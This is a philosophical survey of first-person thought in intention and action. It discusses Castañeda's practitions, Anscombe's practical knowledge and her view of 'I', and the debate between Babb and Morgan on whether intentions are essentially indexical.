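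Sportiche objects that these truth conditions are too weak. Suppose Peter has heard that John hopes Ann will win, but doesn't know that John believes he is Ann. The sentence "Peter thinks John hopes to win" would then be false. Yet Peter does think John hopes Ann will win, and Ann is who John thinks he is, so according to Sportiche the standard analysis makes the sentence true. It is not clear that it does. Peter supposes that John knows he is John, so in the pairs that represent John's hopes as Peter understands them, a is John, and nothing guarantees that a wins. The analysis makes the sentence true only if we rely on our own knowledge of who John thinks he is, which Peter lacks.

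English speakers normally say "John hopes to be proud of himself" even if John is convinced that he is a woman. This is another of Sportiche's problems, because in every pair that fits John's hopes a is a woman, so one might expect "herself". The form of the pronoun usually follows the speaker's view of John, while PRO conveys that John has a first-person thought. Kapitan's analysis of "he himself" separates the reporter's contribution from the thinker's in much the same way.

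Higginbotham keeps propositions as the contents of attitudes and looks for the first-person element in what PRO refers back to. If e is Ana's state of intending, his treatment of "want" suggests this analysis of "Ana intends to go home":

there is a state e such that intend (Ana, [the subject of e goes home], e)

In words, Ana is in a state of intending, and the content of that state is that whoever is in it goes home. Since the content identifies the person who is to go home through the state, Ana cannot have the intention and be mistaken about who that person is. Higginbotham concludes that there is in a sense nothing special about the first person, because a time can enter a thought in the same way, as the time of the thought. Fiorin and Delfitto (2014) criticise the analysis in *Control, Attitudes de se and Immunity to Error Through Misidentification*. An obvious worry is that "the subject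 of e" looks like one more description of Ana, and every description considered so far needed a linking belief before she could act on it. So Higginbotham has to maintain that she doesn't first pick out a state and then discover that it is hers.

### Stopping and being stopped

A person can think of herself in the first-person way without intending to do anything herself. Higginbotham (2003) discusses Michael Martin's example of a smoker. If I intend to stop smoking, Higginbotham says, I intend to be "the agent of my stopping smoking". If I merely intend that I stop, and pay someone to confiscate my cigarettes, I still have no doubt that I am the person who is to stop. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* gives the example of someone who intends that she go to the store. She could take a pill or get a brain implant that makes her legs carry her there, and what she intended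 would come about even if she did not walk there voluntarily.

The property "λx. x stops smoking" fits both of these intentions, and so does the proposition that the subject of e stops smoking. These analyses account for self-reference but not for agency. Francescotti holds in *Intention, Action, and De Se Indexicality* that anyone who intends to do something also intends that she herself do it, but that intending that she herself do it is arguably not enough for intending to do it.

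If the content includes agency as one more fact about the person, as in "λx. x is the agent of x's stopping smoking", he can still try to bring that fact about indirectly. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to make him decide to stop next week and then stop by his own efforts. He would now intend that he be the agent of his stopping later, but all he would have undertaken to do himself is pay the hypnotist. Castañeda's theory changes how the content connects the person with the action instead of adding a fact about agency.

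### Practitions

In *Thinking and Doing*, Castañeda represented the sentence "John intends to come" as

John intends-to (I [= John] to come)

The words "I to come" give what John himself would express. The reporter adds "[= John]" to show whom "I" refers to, since a reporter's "I" would normally refer to the reporter. In a 1972 paper, Castañeda had used "shall" where he later used "to". The hall example becomes "The only person in the hall intends-to (I [= the only person in the hall] to go home)". The description appears inside the outer brackets, but it is Ben's, and Ana need not have thought of it.

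"I to come" is not a complete English sentence, and Castañeda did not want it to be one. He thought that practical thinking has contents of its own, which he called practitions. These lines are about the same woman and the same journey:

- Ana will go home.
- Ana to go home.
- I to go home.

"Ana will go home" expresses a proposition, which someone can believe or doubt. "Ana to go home" is a practition, and Ben puts it to Ana whether he orders, begs or advises her to go home. Castañeda called practitions of this kind prescriptions. When Ana decides to go, she accepts "I to go home", which Castañeda called an intention. He used that word for what a person intends, and "intending" for the state of mind. According to Good, in *The Question of Conation in Action Theory*, the "to" is a practical copula, a link that joins the person to the action in a way suited to acting instead of contemplating.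 The theory therefore needs no extra clause about being the agent. It also differs from the view that what Ana intends is just an action, going home, with no agent mentioned.

A proposition is true or false, but a practition is neither. If a crisis keeps Ana at work all night, her prediction "I will be home by seven" turns out to be false. She does not carry out "I to go home", but on Castañeda's theory that does not make it false. (Anscombe would have counted her expression of intention as false.)

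People nonetheless reason with practitions, and some of this reasoning is valid:

- If the last train leaves at ten past six, I to leave at six.
- The last train leaves at ten past six.
- So I to leave at six.

The middle line is a proposition and the conclusion is a practition. A valid argument normally passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, but "I to leave at six" is neither true nor false. Castañeda held that practitions have two other values, which behave in logic as truth and falsehood do. Each practition has exactly one of them, and its denial has the other. He called the favourable value Legitimacy. Roughly, a practition has it if the action fits the ends and circumstances that matter to the decision. Legitimacy differs from success, because Ana may have every reason to leave at six and still find the doors locked. Since orders and intentions are both practitions, Castañeda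 could use one logic for both and explain how practical reasoning combines them with plain facts.

### What moves the agent

Castañeda also used practitions to explain how thought causes action. On his view, as Bratman (1999) explains in *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action*, to believe that it will rain is to fully endorse a proposition, and to intend to run is to fully endorse the practition "I to run". The attitude is the same in both cases, and only the contents differ. Many other philosophers would say that believing one will run and intending to run are different attitudes, possibly towards the same proposition.

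Myles Brand thought that the theory left out whatever moves a person to act. He asked what kind of mental event could immediately cause an action. Davidson had answered with a favourable attitude and a belief, but Wilfrid Sellars found this too unspecific and proposed the intention to do something here and now. Castañeda had gone further by describing what such an intending contains. On his account, someone who jumps intentionally focuses on himself and on jumping, and this produces the thought "I (to) jump". Brand asks us to imagine a man in a room where he could jump up and touch the ceiling. The man can focus on himself doing this indefinitely and still not jump. Brand concluded that the cause of the jump must also include something that moves him to jump, which he called the conative component of intending. He hoped that the psychology of motivation would help to explain it.

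Good replies that Brand has overlooked half of the theory. Focusing produces only the practition, and the man does not intend to jump until he endorses it. Endorsing it makes him jump, unless something prevents him. Good contrasts this with endorsing the proposition "I will jump", which a person can do without jumping. The man in Brand's room has thought about "I (to) jump" but hasn't endorsed it, so on Castañeda's theory he should indeed stay where he is.

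That rebuts the charge that Castañeda relied on focusing alone, but it is less clear that it answers Brand's original question. If endorsement is the same attitude in belief and in intention, and endorsing a proposition moves nobody, the power to cause movement has to come from the practition. Good says that practitions produce action "by their nature", when endorsed, but that nature needs more explanation if we are to understand why accepting one content moves the body and accepting another doesn't. The theory also has to account for timing. At half past five Ana accepts "I to go home at six" and stays in her chair. The theory has to say that at six she comes to accept "I to go home now", so "now" is as necessary for setting her in motion as "I" is.

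Bratman calls Castañeda's theory one of the most subtle and thorough of its time, but he challenges its basic conception of practical thinking. His own account begins with the attitude of intending, which he regards as a distinctive kind of commitment that settles what a person will do and gives her a fixed point for the rest of her plans. On a view like this, Ana can both predict and intend that she will go home, and the difference between these states does not require a special "to" in what she intends.

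A philosopher who gives up practitions for this reason still has to decide how the content of Ana's intention represents her, because J. Johnson could be just as committed to J. Johnson's going home and never buy a ticket.

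## How people know what they intend

Ben may know that Ana intends to go home because she told him or because he saw her packing her bag. Ana doesn't need such evidence to know her own intention. When a friend asks what she is doing this evening, she considers whether to go home, and once she has decided, she can say what she intends.

Ana's intention therefore involves the first person in a way besides being about herself. Ben may know exactly who her intention is about and still have to find out that she has it. He also cannot settle what she intends by making up his own mind, although he can try to persuade her.

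### Reasons and evidence

On Anscombe's account, a speaker supports an expression of intention with reasons for acting, but supports a prediction with evidence. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, points out that commands resemble expressions of intention in this respect. People defend a command by explaining what good it would do, not by showing that someone will probably obey it.

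The wording alone doesn't show which kind of statement someone is making. In one of Anscombe's examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of the nurse, "Nurse will take you to the operating theatre." With this one sentence, the doctor informs the patient, gives the nurse an order and expresses an intention. The word "I" doesn't show the kind of statement either. *Naïve Rationalization* (Schwenkler, 2024) contrasts "I'm breaking these eggs because I'm making an omelet" with "I am gaining weight because I am drinking a milkshake every day". People might learn from a dietitian why they are gaining weight, but it would be strange for them to learn from a dietitian that they are breaking eggs to make an omelet.

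Anscombe distinguished expressions of intention from mere predictions by the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if that question applies to what someone says she is going to do, she has expressed an intention. The question still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", but not if it is "I didn't know I was doing that". A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. On Anscombe's account, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, though he performs only one action. Whether he acts intentionally thus depends partly on what he knows about his own action.

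### The shopping list

Suppose Ana takes a shopping list to the supermarket, and a detective follows her and writes down what she puts in her basket. Both lists say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his list, and he can correct it by crossing out "butter". Ana has made a mistake in her shopping, which she can correct by going back to the shelf but not by writing "margarine" on her list.

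Anscombe used the shopper's and detective's lists in *Intention* to introduce practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions. Philosophers now describe the difference between the lists as one of "direction of fit". The detective's list is supposed to fit the basket, while the basket is supposed to fit the shopper's list. Anscombe borrowed a remark from Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus to say that the shopper's mistake is one of performance, not of judgment.

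Some mismatches involve no mistake in performance. For example, Ana may have decided at the shelf that margarine would do. Or the shop may not sell butter, in which case the fault lies in her plan.

Suppose Ana watches the shop's security film afterwards and lists what she bought. If she recognises herself, she may write "I bought margarine", which expresses a first-person thought. But her list is still like the detective's rather than the shopper's, because if it didn't match what she bought, the mistake would be in the list. So thinking of oneself as oneself is not enough for the kind of knowledge Anscombe had in mind.

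The example doesn't explain why we should speak of knowledge. If Ana's sister had written the list and told her to buy everything on it, coming home with margarine would still be a mistake in performance. Yet an order is not knowledge, as Anscombe acknowledged. Hubbs thinks this is why Anscombe's comparison between intentions and commands leaves the main problem unsolved, which is to explain what Ana knows when she says "I'm buying butter" and how she knows it.

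### Knowledge without observation

Most people can say without looking whether their legs are crossed. Anscombe held that they don't work this out from a sensation they could describe separately. She called this knowledge without observation, and insisted that it counted as knowledge only because people could get it wrong. Rachael Wiseman, in *What am I and What am I doing?*, finds three conditions for such knowledge in Anscombe's discussion. The speaker must be exercising an ability to say how things are with her, not guessing. The ability must not work through the senses. Other people must be able to check what she says by looking at her.

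It is harder to see how this could apply to painting a wall yellow, since the painter surely has to look at the wall. Wiseman explains Anscombe's answer with an example about voting. A woman believes that it is Thursday and that people can vote at the library on Thursday, so she sets off to vote there. If both beliefs are correct, she is voting intentionally and can know this without observing what she is doing. She may have checked a calendar to find out the day, but she doesn't watch herself walking to the library and infer that she is on her way to vote. Her knowledge comes from knowing how to vote and using that ability.

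A person with a false belief can be wrong about what she is doing. In Anscombe's example, a man is pumping water to refill the supply of a house. If the pipe is sound, an onlooker can see that he is replenishing the supply, and the man knows this too, because he is doing it. If the pipe has a hole in it, no water reaches the house, but he will describe what he is doing in the same words. Anscombe thought that when things go well, the man knows without observation the same fact that the onlooker observes. She rejected the view, which the broken pipe may suggest, that all he ever knows without observation is that he is trying to replenish the supply.

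Part of her defence is that someone who points out the hole doesn't contradict the man in the relevant way. To do that, they would have to say "Oh, no, you aren't" and attack the pipe with a pickaxe. She compares this to a case where a doctor orders a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier's teeth are false, so he takes them out and hands them to the doctor. He has shown that nobody can carry out the order as the doctor meant it, but only the order "Do not clench your teeth" would contradict it.

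This defence can't be complete, because whatever contradicts the man at the pump, he does not know that he is refilling the supply when the water is running into the ground. Hubbs claims only that the comparison makes it plausible that the man and the onlooker know the same fact, perhaps only when the pipe is sound. Failing to finish an action causes less trouble, because one can still have been doing it. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, notes that "I am crossing the street" can be true of someone whom a bus will knock down halfway across. The man at the pump, however, has made no progress towards filling the tank.

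Anscombe raised the problem again using the example of a man who directs a building project he can't see. He can say what the builders are doing because he gave the orders, but they may have ignored him. Many readers have taken her to mean that his knowledge is somehow independent of what happens. Ozaltun argues that they misread her, and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what happens.

### Whether "I" refers

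Ana can know what she intends without observing anyone, so she doesn't have to pick out the right person first. Anscombe connected this with the much more surprising claim that the word "I" does not refer to anyone.

In "The First Person", included in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe argued that it isn't enough to explain "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. Suppose John Smith reads aloud from a will that mentions John Horatio Auberon Smith, not realising that he is that man. He is speaking of himself, but he isn't using the name as people use "I". One could add that a person who says "I" knows that he is speaking of he himself. But Anscombe thought that this "he himself", which Castañeda called a quasi-indicator, could be explained only in terms of "I", so the explanation would be circular.

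Anscombe went on to imagine a society in which everyone has a letter from B to Z on their chest and back, where they can't see it, and the letter A on the inside of their wrist. They use the other letters to report what other people do, and "A" to report what they observe themselves doing. So "A" is a name that each person uses only for themselves. Yet Anscombe denied that using it showed self-consciousness, and suggested that readers could imagine machines with scanners instead of people.

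In *The First Person and "The First Person"*, Noonan reconstructs the rest of Anscombe's argument. She assumed that people can use a name or a demonstrative only if they have some conception of what it stands for. Someone who has lost their memory and is getting no information from their senses can still think "I", even though they aren't aware of their body. If "I" has to stand for something present to them even then, the only candidate seems to be the kind of bodiless thinking self that Descartes believed in. Anscombe found this intolerable and concluded that "I" was not a referring expression.

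According to Wiseman, one cannot accept Anscombe's account of action and reject her claim about "I". Unlike the people who use "A", someone who says "I am replenishing the water supply" because she is doing it doesn't have to observe herself to find out what she is doing. On Wiseman's reading, the speaker does what the description says and can say that she is doing it, without singling out a person and connecting the description with that person. Wiseman adds that the people who use "A" have no concept of intention, and that a person who could not move or hold a posture at will could have practical knowledge only by giving orders.

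Most philosophers have not been persuaded that "I" does not refer. Peter van Inwagen thought a simple inference was enough to refute the claim. If I am Elizabeth Anscombe, and Elizabeth Anscombe wrote *Intention*, then I wrote *Intention*. It is hard to see why this inference is valid if "I" has no more reference than "if" or "however". Botterell and Stainton, in *An Anscombean Reference for 'I'?*, think the objection is so obvious that Anscombe can't have held the view it refutes. She did accept that a statement beginning with "I" is true only if the rest of it is true of the speaker.

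Noonan offers a better reason for resisting Anscombe's conclusion. Her list of referring expressions leaves out words like "here" and "now", the group to which "I" most obviously belongs. The rule for "I" is that, for any person x, when x uses "I", x refers to x. This rule is not circular, because it doesn't contain "himself". It also doesn't require the speaker to have any particular conception of who she is, just as someone can say "now" without knowing the time. Noonan still thinks Anscombe was largely right, because speakers can refer to themselves without identifying themselves. He even allows that "I" might sometimes fail to refer.

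If Noonan is right about this, one of Wiseman's two doctrines can be true without the other. Ana knows what she is doing without observation, so she doesn't need to identify herself to say what it is. To conclude from this that "I" doesn't refer, we would also have to assume that every act of reference requires the speaker to identify something. Anscombe assumed this when she compared "I" with names and demonstratives, but her account of the shopper and the man at the pump doesn't depend on it.

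### How a court finds out

A jury has to work out from evidence what a defendant intended, whereas he decided it himself. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff describes how judges tell juries to infer intention from what the defendant did, what he said and the circumstances. The law has also presumed that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. The jury can treat the defendant's own statement of what he intended as further evidence, and can disbelieve it.

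Many judges and legal writers explain this by saying that nobody can look into another person's mind. Duff thinks this explanation rests on a mistaken picture, in which we see only bodies moving and infer hidden intentions by analogy with our own case. But one case is a poor basis for conclusions about everyone else, and on this picture nobody could ever check those conclusions. A confession wouldn't help, because we would have to infer that the sounds were meant as speech. Trials don't proceed this way either. In one murder case Duff discusses, the argument about what a Mr Moloney intended began from the fact that he had pulled the trigger of a gun, not that his finger had moved.

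Anscombe thought that one could often say what a person intended just by saying what he was doing. Speaks notes that when asked what a person is doing, we usually list intentional actions. A colleague who sees Ana walking towards the station with her bag hardly needs a theory of her mind to say that she is going home.

Conduct sometimes reveals much less. Duff mentions someone who puts sugar in his aunt's tea. This is attempted murder only if he believes the sugar is poison and intends to kill her. A jury would need evidence of his beliefs, perhaps a letter or a conversation, while he could say why he was doing it without consulting it. His word isn't final, however. In Anscombe's variation on the pump story, the man knows the water will poison the people in the house but says he is only doing his usual job. She asked whether he could determine what he intended just by saying so. If he had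 gone out of his way to pump poisoned water, nobody would have to believe him.

### The carbon copies

Donald Davidson (1978) described a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doubts whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is surely making ten copies intentionally, but he doesn't know that he is. The example counts against Anscombe's claim that people know what they are intentionally doing. Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, reports that many philosophers think such cases are common.

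One reply is that the man knows he is writing and trying to make ten copies. That is true, but it gives up Anscombe's position on the man at the pump, whose knowledge she refused to reduce to knowledge of an attempt.

A better reply depends on what the man will do next. McDowell says that someone in the middle of an action intends to do whatever is still needed to finish it. If the man will check the bottom sheet and rewrite any copies that are too faint, he may know that he is making ten copies even though he doubts that this attempt will produce them all. Similarly, a baker can know that she is making a cake before she knows whether the first batch of eggs is fresh. But this reply doesn't apply if the man has only one sheet of each kind and a courier is waiting at the door. He can still succeed, and he would still do so intentionally. A person can therefore do something intentionally without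 knowing that they are doing it.

The man with the carbon paper doubts whether he is making ten copies, but he doesn't doubt that he is trying to. Schwenkler observes that people who aren't sure a light works don't say "I am flipping the switch because I am turning on the light". They say that they want to turn it on. The man can likewise say "I'm pressing hard because I want ten copies" without looking at the bottom sheet, because he needs evidence only to know whether he is succeeding.

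### People who misreport their choices

People can also be wrong about their own decisions. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

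Participants noticed at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to only about a quarter. The rest generally explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called the effect "choice blindness".

The experiment shows that people can confidently answer the question "Why did you choose her?" with a reason they have made up from whatever is in front of them. It doesn't show that people are often wrong about what they are going to do, because the choice was already over, it mattered little, and the experimenters had planted false evidence about it. When a participant pointed to the left-hand photograph, she presumably knew which one she was pointing to. When she explained her choice a few seconds later, she was more like the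 detective than the shopper, because she was using the photograph in her hand as evidence.

Anscombe's account can allow for errors like these, since she never claimed that people were infallible about themselves. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces her idea to Wittgenstein's remarks on the position of the limbs, and argues that statements of intention must be open to correction in a different way from statements about the limbs. If Ana says that her legs are crossed and they aren't, she is wrong about her legs. If she says "I'm going home" and then walks to the office out of habit, she may have been right about her intention and gone the wrong way.

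But Ana can be wrong about her intention too. Suppose she has said every evening for a month that she is going to leave at six, and has stayed at her desk until nine, though nothing kept her there. Ben may reasonably conclude that she doesn't intend to leave at six, and he may understand her better than she understands herself. Ben can respond to this evidence only by changing his mind about what she intends. Ana can agree with him, but she can also decide to leave at six after all, and go.

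## Whether every intention is about the person who has it

When Ana intends to go home, her intention is about Ana. Many intentions seem to be about something else. She might say "I intend that the hall be empty by six", which mentions a room and a time but not who will empty it. Baker thought that "Jake intends for Dan to go home" leaves out something that Jake himself is going to do. Matthew Babb generalized this claim and used it to argue that intentional action requires first-person thought.

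### Babb's argument

Babb published the argument in *The Essential Indexicality of Intentional Action* (2016):

- Intentional action requires intentions.
- Intentions are essentially indexical.
- So intentional action is essentially indexical.

Babb calls the opening premise, that any intentional action involves an intention, "as close to a truism as one can get", and Daniel Morgan, his main critic, doesn't dispute it. Morgan only notes that people sometimes call an action intentional when the whole creature, rather than some part of it, directs the action. In that sense a spider acts intentionally, though it has no intentions. Francescotti accepts the premise but cautions that it doesn't follow that a particular intentional action could not have taken place without an intention. For example, if Ana locks the front door intentionally tonight, then on some ways of counting actions she could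 have performed that very action absent-mindedly.

Babb's argument depends mostly on the claim that intentions are essentially indexical. By this he means that every intention is about the person who has it, and is about her in the first-person way. This is more specific than saying that every intention is indexical, since an intention might be indexical because it concerns a certain time as "now" or a certain place as "here". Babb follows Castañeda, who holds that the content of an intention always has the form "I to do A".

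"Jill intends to go running" fits the claim that every intention is about the person who has it, because the understood subject of "to go running" is Jill. "Jill intends Jack to go running" doesn't seem to fit, since the runner is Jack. Babb replies that this sentence is incomplete, and that in full it would be "Jill intends to see to it that Jack goes running." In the full sentence, Jill is the one who is to act, and Jack's running is the result she is to bring about.

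### Making someone else's decisions

According to Babb, we can't take the sentence about Jack as it stands because it would give Jill direct authority over Jack's agency. Jill would have that authority only if her decision were itself the decision on which Jack ran, and that would be possible only if she were Jack. She might get Jack to run by nagging him or promising him breakfast, but he would still be the one who decided to go.

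Morgan agrees that nobody can make another person's decisions, and he calls the point "very insightful". But he thinks it has little to do with whether intentions must be first-personal. He offers four sentences to show this:

- Jill intends that Jack be shot in the back.
- Jill intends that Ayers Rock cease to exist.
- Jill intends that there be tea in the cup.
- Jill intends that somebody raise a hand.

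Jack has no decision to make about being shot in the back, and rocks and tea make no decisions at all, so taking these sentences at face value doesn't imply that Jill decides anything for anyone else. Babb therefore needs another reason to think that the sentences require the extra words "see to it that". The sentence about the raised hand helps Morgan least, because somebody has to raise the hand, and if that isn't Jill, she is counting on another person's decision. Morgan doesn't need that sentence, though, since the one about the rock is enough.

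Babb might look for his other reason in the difference between intending and hoping. If Jill were not prepared to do anything about Ayers Rock, we would say she hoped or wished that it would cease to exist. To intend it, she must be committed to acting. This is plausible, but it concerns what the intention leads her to do. Her intention might lead her to act without being about her or her actions, just as thirst leads an animal to drink without being a thought about the animal.

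### An intention about a rock

A worldly intention would be one whose content is a state of the world and does not mention the agent. Morgan describes how Jill could act on one. She forms the intention that Ayers Rock cease to exist, and she presses a button in front of her that launches a missile. Ordinarily she would have considered how to destroy the rock and decided to press the button. In Morgan's story, her nervous system selects the button-pressing without any such decision, just as it selects which muscles to twitch when she moves her arm.

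People move their arms intentionally without intending to twitch any particular muscle, and most of them couldn't name the muscles. In Jill's case the automatic selection of means begins much earlier. She never intends to press the button, to launch the missile, or even to see to it that the rock ceases to exist. Her only intention is about the rock, yet according to the story she destroys it intentionally.

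*Islands of Perspectival Thought* (Morgan 2023) retells another example, from Ofra Magidor. She intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she feels in her pocket for a banknote. To reach the note she has to move her shoulder blade, but she has no intention about her shoulder blade. If she can reach into her pocket without such an intention, perhaps she can also give to Oxfam without an intention about reaching into her pocket, intending only that Oxfam get the money.

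A defender of worldly intentions has to explain what the agent knows about her own action. Morgan admits that his story probably doesn't describe how people really act, because a person who destroys a rock with a missile can normally say "I am pressing this button" with authority. If Jill's nervous system had chosen the button without her, she couldn't say this. She would discover her finger on the button, as people discover that they have been tapping a foot. By Anscombe's test she would not be pressing the button intentionally, since she would answer "Why are you pressing that?" by saying she hadn't known she was. To accept the story, we would then have to accept that she intentionally destroyed the rock by doing something she did not do intentionally. The man with the carbon paper is not a precedent for this, because he knew that he was pressing hard and why.

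The defender also has to say what makes Jill's state an intention, when many other people merely want the rock destroyed. The answer would be easy for the gods that Cappelen and Dever (2017) imagine in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, who can put a beer on the table just by intending that there be one there. Jill has no such power, so something in her has to find a movement she can make that would lead to the rock's destruction, and start it. If this process has to represent which body is Jill's, Babb may ask whether the first-person element has only moved from the intention to the process that carries it out. The defender will answer that the process need not represent this, just as a digestive system works on the right body without representing whose it is.

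Morgan considers whether there might be a limit, even for a god, on how much an agent can leave to automatic processes. If there is, acting on a worldly intention would be impossible in some way that isn't obvious. But anyone who thinks it is impossible has to explain why, and Babb's point about other people's decisions doesn't do that. In *Impersonal Intentions* Morgan left it open whether anyone could act on such an intention. By 2023 he was defending cases of Magidor's kind as genuine actions.

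### Millikan's self-name

Suppose Babb is right about Ayers Rock, and Jill really intends that she see to it that the rock ceases to exist. It still doesn't follow that her intention is indexical, because she might think of herself by name.

Ruth Millikan believes that everyone who intends to do something represents themselves in the intention, using an inner name that she calls an active self-name. Morgan writes Millikan's as "@RM". When she intends to go running, her mind contains something like the sentence "@RM runs", stored where it can control what she does. She says "I" when she expresses the intention aloud, because that is the English word for expressing thoughts of this sort. But Jill's self-name is "@Jill", and Millikan holds that "@Jill" and "@RM" are different names, like "Ana" and "Ben", rather than a single word whose reference changes.

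Babb's argument about decisions doesn't count against this view. When Jill intends something about @Jill, she isn't deciding for Jack, because @Jill is not a way of thinking about Jack. She also has no doubt whom her intention concerns, and if asked, she will say "It's about me."

Morgan points out that we are free to define any thought people express with "I" as first-personal, but that this wouldn't answer Millikan's question. She asks whether Jill and Jack think of themselves by means of one kind of mental sign, which refers to whoever is using it, or whether each of them has a private name, and the definition would apply in both cases.

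Millikan needs an account of why @RM refers to her. In *Accidentally about me*, Morgan (2018) takes a position much closer to Babb's and argues that the only good account turns the name into an indexical. He imagines that Millikan forms an intention with the content "*t* takes a step backward", where *t* refers to her because she happens to be Josh Dever's favourite author. If she then steps back, she has done what the intention required, but only by luck. If Dever had preferred the historian Eric Hobsbawm, the intention would have required Hobsbawm to step back, but Millikan's legs would still have moved, because a person's intentions act directly on her own body.

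If *t* referred to Millikan simply because the intention was hers, her stepping back would not be luck. But then @Jill refers to Jill and @RM refers to Millikan for the same reason, which is that each belongs to the person thinking. Morgan sees nothing else that could make them two names. They are one sign whose reference varies with the thinker, which fits Millikan's own definition of an indexical as a sign with no constant referent.

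Millikan could reply that "Ana" and "Ben" also refer to their bearers for the same general reason, that somebody gave them those names, and are still two names. She wants to explain how all names refer by their biological function, and she could say that @RM refers to her because it has the function of guiding her body in particular. Whether @RM is a name depends on what a sign just like it would refer to in Jack's mind. It is a name if that sign would still refer to Millikan, but Morgan is right if it would refer to Jack.

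### Two appointments at four o'clock

Babb's other argument starts from how people deal with conflicting intentions. On Monday Jill forms the intention to phone her mother at four on Thursday. On Wednesday she forgets about the call and agrees to meet her boss at that time, the only time the boss is free. She then realises that she can't do both. Babb thinks that a "mere computer" with two such intentions would crash, whereas Jill recognises the conflict, "qua herself", and makes an executive decision to give up one intention or both. Babb concludes that making a decision requires the agent herself to be part of the process.

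Babb cites Castañeda and Tyler Burge in support. Castañeda held that nobody can decide what to do from a third-person point of view, because that would be mere calculation. Burge held that nobody can fully understand the concept of reason without having the concept that "I" expresses. Burge's claim is weaker, as Babb recognises, since someone might reason well without fully understanding what reason is.

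Morgan doesn't think the comparison with a computer helps. If a mere computer by definition doesn't act intentionally, then Jill isn't one, but nothing follows about her intentions. If it does act intentionally, though not always on first-person intentions, then Babb can't assume that Jill isn't one, because that is what he has to prove. The remark about crashing is also doubtful as a description of computers, since a calendar program that finds two appointments at four o'clock displays a warning instead of crashing.

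Morgan credits a related but better argument to an anonymous referee. If Jill intends to phone her mother at four and also to be in a meeting then, she is irrational. If Jill intends to phone and Jack intends to stop her, their intentions also conflict, but neither need be irrational. So perhaps a rational person has to monitor her own intentions, and to do this she has to think of them as her own.

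Morgan replies that Jill would watch for conflicts among her intentions only in order to remove them, and an automatic process might do that without any thought on her part. Even if she has to notice the conflict, someone who accepts Millikan's view can say that Jill notices that one of @Jill's intentions conflicts with another. But the referee's argument fails even if we grant that she must think "I intend this, and I also intend that," because a thought about an intention can be first-personal when the intention is not. Morgan compares this to someone realising "I believe that climate change is real, and I believe that it isn't." The realisation is about the person who has it, although the two beliefs are about the climate.

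### Why only some of them lead to action

Morgan admits that he has no clear counterexample to Babb. Whenever someone offers a supposed worldly intention, Babb can point to a similar intention that is about the agent and say the agent had that one all along. So Morgan also asks what would follow if Babb were right.

In a version of Perry's supermarket case about intention, a shopper intends that the messy shopper stop making a mess. When he discovers that he is the messy shopper, he comes to intend that he himself stop. Philosophers have wanted to know why, after the discovery but not before, he was in a state that could lead him directly to stop. If Babb is right, both intentions are first-personal, because the shopper's original intention was that *he* see to it that the messy shopper stopped. So the difference can't be that only the second intention is first-personal. The shopper needed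 the right sort of first-person intention, and we would still have to say what makes it the right sort.

Babb could answer that both intentions lead to action, since chasing the trail of sugar was the shopper's way of getting the messy shopper to stop, and that only the position of "I" in the content changed. Before the discovery, "I" stood only for the person who was to see to it that the messy shopper stopped, and afterwards it also stood for the person who was to stop. This seems right as far as it goes, but it explains the change by where "I" occurs in a particular intention. The general claim that "I" occurs in every intention adds nothing to that explanation.

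Morgan expects a good explanation of the supermarket case to extend to three others:

- A man intends to leave for his meeting at three but, like Perry's professor, stays in his office because he doesn't know that it is now three.
- A man in pain fills in a questionnaire. He answers "yes" to "I am in pain" and "don't know" to "The messy shopper is in pain", although he is the messy shopper.
- An impulsive man never forms plans for later, so that we can explain what he does by his desires alone. He desires that S eat but does not have the desire he would express as "I eat". He is S, and he doesn't eat.

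Babb's claim about intentions can't cover these cases, and the corresponding claims about other states are false. Intentions are not always about the present, since someone can intend at four o'clock to do something at five. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is not about the believer, and people desire many things that have nothing to do with them.

This objection depends on the expectation that the four cases share an explanation, and Morgan himself later gave reasons to doubt that they do. In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, he argues that thoughts about oneself and thoughts about the present have much less in common than philosophers usually assume. In his 2023 paper he goes further and argues that action requires thought about "now" but not about oneself. If so, the man in his office and the man in the supermarket may need separate explanations. The difficulty about the two intentions in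 the supermarket remains, because it doesn't depend on the other cases.

### Intending an act

Babb's claim and the worldly alternative both assume that a whole sentence, such as "I see to it that Ayers Rock ceases to exist" or "Ayers Rock ceases to exist", could express the content of an intention. They disagree over whether the sentence mentions the agent. Annette Baier and Jennifer Hornsby reject the shared assumption and hold that what a person intends is an act, such as going home or phoning one's mother. Lucy Campbell argued in *Propositionalism about Intention* (2018) that this ought to be the default position, and that philosophers who take the content to be a proposition have not yet justified their view.

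An act is something to do, and different people can do the same act. The recipe instruction "whisk the eggs" doesn't mention the cook, and nobody who decides to follow it has to work out who should whisk. Similarly, if the content of Ana's intention is just going home, it contains no "I" and no name or description of her. She needs no linking belief, because the content has nothing for her to link to herself. She also can't carry out the intention by sending Femi home, because she would not then have gone home.

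This view also explains Babb's observation about Jack. Jill can't intend Jack's running because it isn't something she can do. She can only intend her own acts, such as waking him up and finding his shoes. On this view, Babb's observation is still true, but it no longer supports the conclusion that her intention contains an indexical.

The view resembles Lewis's, which would make the content of Ana's intention the property of going home. But the smoker could come to have the property of stopping smoking because somebody took his cigarettes away, whereas stopping, as an act, is something he has to do. Castañeda's practitions also differ from acts, because "I to go home" contains "I" and the act of going home does not.

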